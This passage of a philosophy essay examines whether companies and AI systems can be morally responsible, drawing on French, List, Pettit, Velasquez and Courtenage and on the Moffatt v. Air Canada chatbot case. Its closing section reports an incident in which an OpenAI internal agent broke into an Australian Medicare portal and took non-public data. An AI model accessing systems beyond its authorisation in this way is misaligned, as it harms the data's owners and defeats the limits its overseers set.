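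Herbert's company is the same under all these rules. Legislators choose between them by considering which will deter crime, what prosecutors can prove and who can fairly bear the cost. Ferry companies were no more able to understand right and wrong after Parliament changed the law on manslaughter than they were before. Maritime law lets people sue a ship by name, but nobody infers from this that the ship is a moral agent.

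Some rules seem to describe a fault in the company itself. Australia's criminal code, for example, lets prosecutors prove a company's intention by showing that its "corporate culture" encouraged or tolerated the crime. This would be more than a legal device if a company could really have intentions that none of its employees has.

### How a company could have its own reasons

The philosopher Peter French argued in 1979 that a corporation could be held morally responsible because it has what he called a corporate internal decision structure. *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility* (Courtenage, 2023) describes the two parts of this structure as an organisational chart, which shows people's roles and how they relate to each other, and policies for making decisions. Together they turn some of people's actions into acts of the company.

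Suppose the board of Herbert's company votes to buy the hiring system. One director wants to help the vendor, where his son works, another wants to get home, and the third admires the chief executive and always votes with her. According to the proposal, the system will save £300,000 a year, and company policy is to approve any purchase that pays for itself within two years. On French's account, the company bought the system to save money, although no director voted for it for that reason. An agreement between the same three people in a pub would not have been a decision by the company.

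The reason written in the proposal could be a pretext. One test is whether the finance department would have sent the proposal back if the saving had turned out to be an arithmetical mistake. If so, the policy controlled the decision. If the purchase would have gone ahead anyway, the company's stated reason explains no more than a fluent but false explanation from a piece of software.

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Christian List argues more generally that some organisations are agents. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as pursuing profit, and scholars of international relations treat states as pursuing power or security. If these explanations are indispensable, List argues, we have a provisional reason to think that firms and states really have goals, just as the success of physics is a reason to believe in electromagnetic fields. The argument applies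 only to organised groups, not to a collection of people such as the pedestrians who happen to be on a street. Philosophers call an organised group a group agent when it forms judgements and acts on them as a unit.

Having goals isn't enough for moral responsibility, since a cat has goals too. List therefore adapts three conditions that he and Philip Pettit set out in a 2011 book, under which an entity is "fit to be held responsible":

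1. *Moral agency*: it can judge which of its choices are right or wrong, and respond appropriately to those judgements.
2. *Knowledge*: it has the information it needs to judge its choices morally, or reasonable access to that information.
3. *Control*: it has the control it needs to choose between its options.

The second and third are close to the epistemic and control conditions that Herbert has to meet. List suggests that a company might satisfy the first through compliance departments and ethics committees that judge what it may do and have the power to stop it. Pettit calls such a company "conversable", meaning that others can challenge it with reasons and get reasons back. If April's lawyer shows that the ranking penalises Black women and the company suspends it, the company has responded to a moral reason. But an ethics committee does not help a company meet the first condition if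 its decisions never change what the company does.

### A loan that most of the officers oppose

List and Pettit also have to show that a company's judgement is more than a summary of its members' judgements, and they rely on a problem about voting to do so. Suppose a bank's three credit officers, Ana, Ben and Carla, must approve a loan if the applicant's income and payment history are both good, and otherwise reject it.

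| | Is the income good? | Is the payment history good? | Approve the loan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority verdicts are inconsistent even though each officer's own views are consistent. In three separate votes, each decided two to one, the officers find that the income is good, find that the history is good, and reject the loan that these findings require them to approve.

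The bank can avoid the contradiction by having the officers vote only on the loan, but then it cannot give the rejected applicant a reason, because most of the officers think her income is high enough and most think her payment history is good enough. Or the bank can have them vote only on income and payment history, and apply its rule to the results. It can then always explain its decision, but in this case it approves a loan that Ben and Carla both oppose.

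With a third requirement, the bank can reach a decision that every officer opposes. Suppose the applicant must also offer good security. Ana now doubts only the security, Ben only the history and Carla only the income. Each requirement passes by two votes to one, so the bank approves the loan, although all three officers think it should refuse. Formal results show that the problem is general. As List explains, a group that wants to be rational often cannot form each of its judgements by counting its members' views on that question. The members' attitudes on all the questions, taken together, still determine the group's attitudes.

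If the borrower defaults, it would be odd to blame Ben for approving her loan, since he answered the question about her income honestly and would have turned her down. It is also hard to blame Ana or Carla. The bank's decision therefore isn't any officer's decision, which is a good reason not to treat "the bank decided" as shorthand for "the officers decided".

It doesn't follow that the bank is a moral agent. A spreadsheet could count the same votes and apply the same rule, and nobody would say that it had judged the applicant creditworthy. Whoever chose the rule may be to blame if it was reckless. The bank looks more like an agent if its officers notice that they all oppose the loan, reopen the question of the security and change the rule for the next case. The bank would then be correcting its own reasoning in response to a reason, which the spreadsheet can't do.

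### Intentions, guilt and punishment

Manuel Velasquez has argued since 1983 that companies are not morally responsible for anything. On his view, someone is responsible for an act only if they formed the intention to do it and carried it out with their own body. In a company, only the people have intentions and bodies. When Herbert clicks "reject", the intention and the movement are his, not the company's. When people say that the company intended to save money, Velasquez thinks they are speaking figuratively, as gardeners do when they say that a plant "wants" water. David Rönnegard defended a similar view in *The Fallacy of Corporate Moral Agency* (2015), arguing that companies lack the intentions and autonomy that moral agency requires.

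The requirement about bodies seems too strict. A general who orders a massacre by telephone is responsible for it although other people fire the guns. Velasquez can reply that the general at least speaks into the telephone, whereas a company can do nothing unless a person acts for it. He is right about companies, but the loan shows that the person who acts may not have the intention that explains the act. Ben helped to approve a loan without intending to, and the plan to lend to anyone who meets the three requirements is in the bank's rules. Whether such a plan is a real intention depends on what intentions are, as it does for software.

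Amy Sepinwall objects instead that companies have no feelings. She thinks the purpose of blame is to make its target feel guilty, and a company cannot feel guilt, so blaming it is inappropriate however sophisticated its committees are. Courtenage reports a related argument by Matthew Baddorf, who holds that holding offenders accountable means wanting them to realise what they have done to you, and that a company cannot realise this because it has no consciousness.

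Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess answered this kind of objection in 2017 by asking what guilt contributes to moral life. A person who feels guilt accepts that she has violated a demand she takes seriously, which makes her ready to apologise, repair the damage and act differently. They argue that a company can have states that play the same role. It can be committed to treating applicants fairly, recognise through its procedures that it has not done so, and change its conduct for that reason, even if nothing in it feels bad. Hess holds that a company's structure can contain a coherent set of commitments "about how the world is and what matters in it".

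This reply does not satisfy anyone who thinks the painful feeling is the point of guilt. The same disagreement arises over whether a machine that feels nothing could be a moral agent, and it ought to have the same answer. Someone who accepts a company's unfelt guilt cannot reject a machine's merely because the machine doesn't feel it. Stephanie Collins tries to distinguish the two cases by arguing that a company's human members, such as Herbert or the chief executive, can be conscious of the company's wrong on its behalf, while a machine has no members who could do this.

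Courtenage rejects the requirement of consciousness. He argues that people don't hold children responsible, though children are conscious, yet they blame and boycott companies, which are not. The point about children shows only that consciousness isn't sufficient, which nobody in this debate denies. The point about companies is also weak, because people can blame things that aren't moral agents, as medieval courts did with pigs. His remark that a boycott translates customers' anger into a form a company can react to is more useful. But a fall in sales may make a company investigate a complaint whether or not the complaint is true, so the reaction alone doesn't show that the company has understood any reproach.

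Velasquez also objects that punishing a company means punishing people, many of them innocent. Suppose a court fines Herbert's company £6 million, and the company pays by cancelling a £3,000 bonus for each of its 2,000 employees. The cleaners lose as much as the managers, and the executive who bought the software has already left with his pension. Blaming "the company" may even help him, because nobody then looks for the person who made the decision.

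This is a serious objection to fines, and a reason to prosecute the executive as well if he was at fault. Some other sanctions, such as an order to replace the hiring process under outside supervision, harm bystanders less. The objection is weaker against the idea that companies can be guilty. Imprisoning a father makes his children suffer, but that does not show he was innocent. However, the father suffers too, whereas it is hard to say who suffers when a company is punished, apart from its people. Those who think wrongdoers deserve to suffer will therefore find the punishment of a company incomplete, though those who want punishment to condemn the wrong and prevent it from happening again need not.

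### Machines made of people

List thinks that philosophers who accept all this about companies should be open to the same conclusion about machines. He sees group agents as a special case of artificial intelligence, whose hardware is people and procedures instead of electronics. Both can represent how things are, have goals and act on them, and both can cause harm for which individuals seem to bear too little responsibility. If a company can be a responsible agent without being human or conscious, he sees no reason in principle why an AI system could not meet the same three conditions. He does not claim that any AI system met them when he wrote, and he calls the technical challenges significant.

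The comparison between companies and machines is most convincing against the claim that only a living thing could be responsible. But Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä, whom List cites, deny that either robots or groups are morally responsible. Someone who is surer that machines are not moral agents than that companies are may follow them and conclude that companies are not moral agents either.

Courtenage accepts that companies are responsible but thinks machines have an excuse. He compares two ways X might get Y to harm Z. X could secretly stand ready to intervene, as Black does in Frankfurt's story, and Y would still be responsible if he harmed Z because he wanted to. Or X could secretly plant the wish to harm Z in Y's mind. Y would then do what he wanted, but his wants would not be his own, and Courtenage thinks Y would not be responsible.

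In Courtenage's view, designers determine what every machine seeks and how it evaluates its options, because otherwise they could not rely on it to serve their purpose. This holds even if the machine chooses partly at random, since the designers decided that it should, or rewrites its own code, since it uses the original design to decide what to rewrite.

A company's founders also design it for a purpose. But the company consists of people whose values the founders did not choose and who can change it from within. Suppose the founders of Herbert's company wanted only profit, and 30 years later the directors, who have come to care about discrimination, adopt a policy of testing all hiring software for it. The founders' design no longer determines the company's aims. Users and engineers could alter the hiring system, but they are not parts of it, so Courtenage doesn't count their freedom as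 the system's.

The argument depends on treating design as manipulation, but Y had wishes of his own before X interfered, whereas a new machine has none for its designers to override. In this respect the machine is more like a child, whose upbringing does not excuse what she does as an adult. Courtenage allows that a very general design might leave a machine free enough to be responsible, although he does not say how general it would have to be. His example of a tight design is a program that classifies faces. It is much harder to tell whether a language model's design is tight or general, because the model can do thousands of tasks, most of which nobody planned individually.

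His account of companies also needs a qualification. Human members free a company from its design only if a member who sees that something is wrong can change what the company does. If 40 managers approve the ranking's rejections every morning without reading them, the company has 40 members with free will but makes no use of it in these decisions.

This is a problem for defenders of corporate agency. If a company can respond to moral reasons only because Herbert and the directors can, Velasquez will ask why anyone should blame the company rather than them. List considers a similar worry and replies that the company as a whole only has to respond to reasons, however it does so. The reply is fair when the procedures add something, as they do in the loan case. It is less convincing for a small firm whose owner makes every decision, because blaming the firm adds nothing to blaming her.

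### What remains when Herbert has an excuse

Pettit used the *Herald of Free Enterprise* ferry disaster to argue that blaming only individuals can leave some responsibility unaccounted for. The official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, yet no one person's failings seemed to match the scale of the disaster. List argues more generally that members of a group are responsible for what it does only to the extent that they knowingly and willingly carried it out, authorised it or designed the organisation. Their shares, he argues, may not add up to the responsibility a single person would have had for the same act.

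Describing blame as a sum can mislead, because blame is not a fixed quantity that people divide between them. If two people push a man off a bridge together, each may be fully to blame for his death. People may also be wrong to feel that the blame they can justly assign is too small for a disaster. List himself warns against inferring that something is responsible merely because this would close a gap in responsibility. A hurricane can do enormous damage for which nobody is to blame, but that doesn't make the hurricane responsible.

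Corporate responsibility is more plausible when the company had knowledge that no single member had. Suppose the complaints desk at Herbert's company has received letters from three Black women with excellent records, an analyst has noticed how few Black women reach the interview stage, and the purchasing department knows the vendor never sent its test results. The people involved each have an innocent explanation for the one fact they know, and the company has no procedure for bringing the facts together. Herbert knows none of this. He has an excuse, and the others may have one, but the company had reasonable access to everything it needed to discover the bias. An American appeals court reasoned similarly in 1987, when it held that a bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew.

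April can then say that the company should have known. Velasquez would take this to mean that whoever should have set up the missing procedure is to blame, and often such a person exists. But if the procedure gradually disappeared over 20 years of reorganisations, each sensible at the time, then either the company is to blame or nobody is.

If the company did bring the facts together, tested the software carefully and still found no problem, it has the same excuse as Herbert, because the knowledge condition applies to companies as well as individuals. When a reviewer is excused, the company can therefore still be responsible for harm that comes from how the organisation works, but there will not be someone to blame for every harm.

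To deal with the remainder in advance, List proposes that regulators license powerful organisations in high-stakes settings only if these have structures that make them fit to be held responsible. Regulators would demand the same of autonomous AI systems or the systems' legal representatives. Where this is unrealistic, he suggests strict liability for owners and operators. He wants to stop anyone from escaping the consequences of a decision because "the algorithm did it". Making legal representatives responsible would certainly give victims somebody to claim from, but as a way to transfer blame it has the same defect as the clause in Herbert's contract.

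### The airline's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back. The website's chatbot told Moffatt that passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of their ticket date, even if they had already travelled. Its answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow requests after travel. Air Canada refused a refund, though one of its employees admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

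In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He wrote that a chatbot is just a part of the website, and that it makes no difference whether a customer gets information from a fixed page or a chatbot.

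Rivers found that Air Canada itself had not taken reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on what it said. He did not apply strict liability or make the airline pay for somebody else's wrong. Moffatt had paid $1,630.36 for flights that should have cost $979.48 at the bereavement rate. The airline had to pay the difference of $650.88, which came to $812.02 with interest and fees.

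The award was meant to put Moffatt in the position they would have been in without the false information. Rivers did not have to find that any employee was careless to make it, and he did not ask whether an airline can feel guilt or understand moral reasons. Carelessness in this part of the law means falling below a standard, which a company can do whether or not it is a moral agent. The decision supports the view that a company cannot blame its software as if the software were independently responsible. It does not show that the company is morally to blame, and a small-claims ruling does not bind other courts.

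Herbert's company could hardly do better with the same defence, since it chose the hiring system and used it to turn April down. She could reasonably seek compensation from the company even if Herbert is blameless. Whether she won would depend on discrimination law, which in some countries does not require her to prove that anyone was careless. A payment would make up for some of what she lost, but she might still want to know whether anybody had done wrong.

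### OpenAI before the Australian inquiry

Money mattered much less in a dispute over Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal agent at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of public models. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. The company reported it on 10 September by emailing an address for cybersecurity tips from the public, and officials noticed the email the next day. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

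On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), he began with an apology and told the hearing, "We should have handled our responsibilities better." Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports him as saying that the company delayed telling those affected because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. He accepted that this was a mistake and that it is better to pass on even partial information. He also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent its email.

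OpenAI described the breach as accidental, but an accident can still result from carelessness. Whether this one did depends on what the company knew about such agents when it released one onto the internet without the usual safeguards. Assessing the delay requires no theory of machine agency. People at OpenAI knew about the breach for at least four weeks and could have phoned Canberra on any day, so they met the knowledge and control conditions that Herbert fails.

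The hearing also looks much like what Pettit means by conversability. The inquiry asked for a reason, and the company gave one, conceded that it was a bad one and announced a change. The new measures listed by The Straits Times include telling affected parties immediately, reviewing tests back to November 2025 and monitoring the training of new models more closely. If OpenAI keeps to them when it is inconvenient, Björnsson and Hess could point to that as corporate guilt. Sepinwall could answer that only Kwon could feel sorry, and perhaps not even he could, since he spoke for the company and may have had no part in the delay. Companies also have an interest in sounding contrite before politicians who may regulate them, so their later conduct is better evidence than the apology. The same is true of a language model that says it is sorry.

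In November the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that one was to consider a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm done by an AI model they developed. Tony Burke, the minister for home affairs, said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Like the Bribery Act, the proposal would make the company answer for its own precautions, so a court would not have to decide what the model intended or whether it could intend anything.

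Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications of the breach minor but the incident completely unacceptable. These judgements are compatible because the first is about the damage and the second is about OpenAI's conduct. The airline could repay Moffatt's loss in full, whether or not anyone there was ashamed. The Australians' main complaint was that OpenAI had known and not told them, which a refund would not have addressed.
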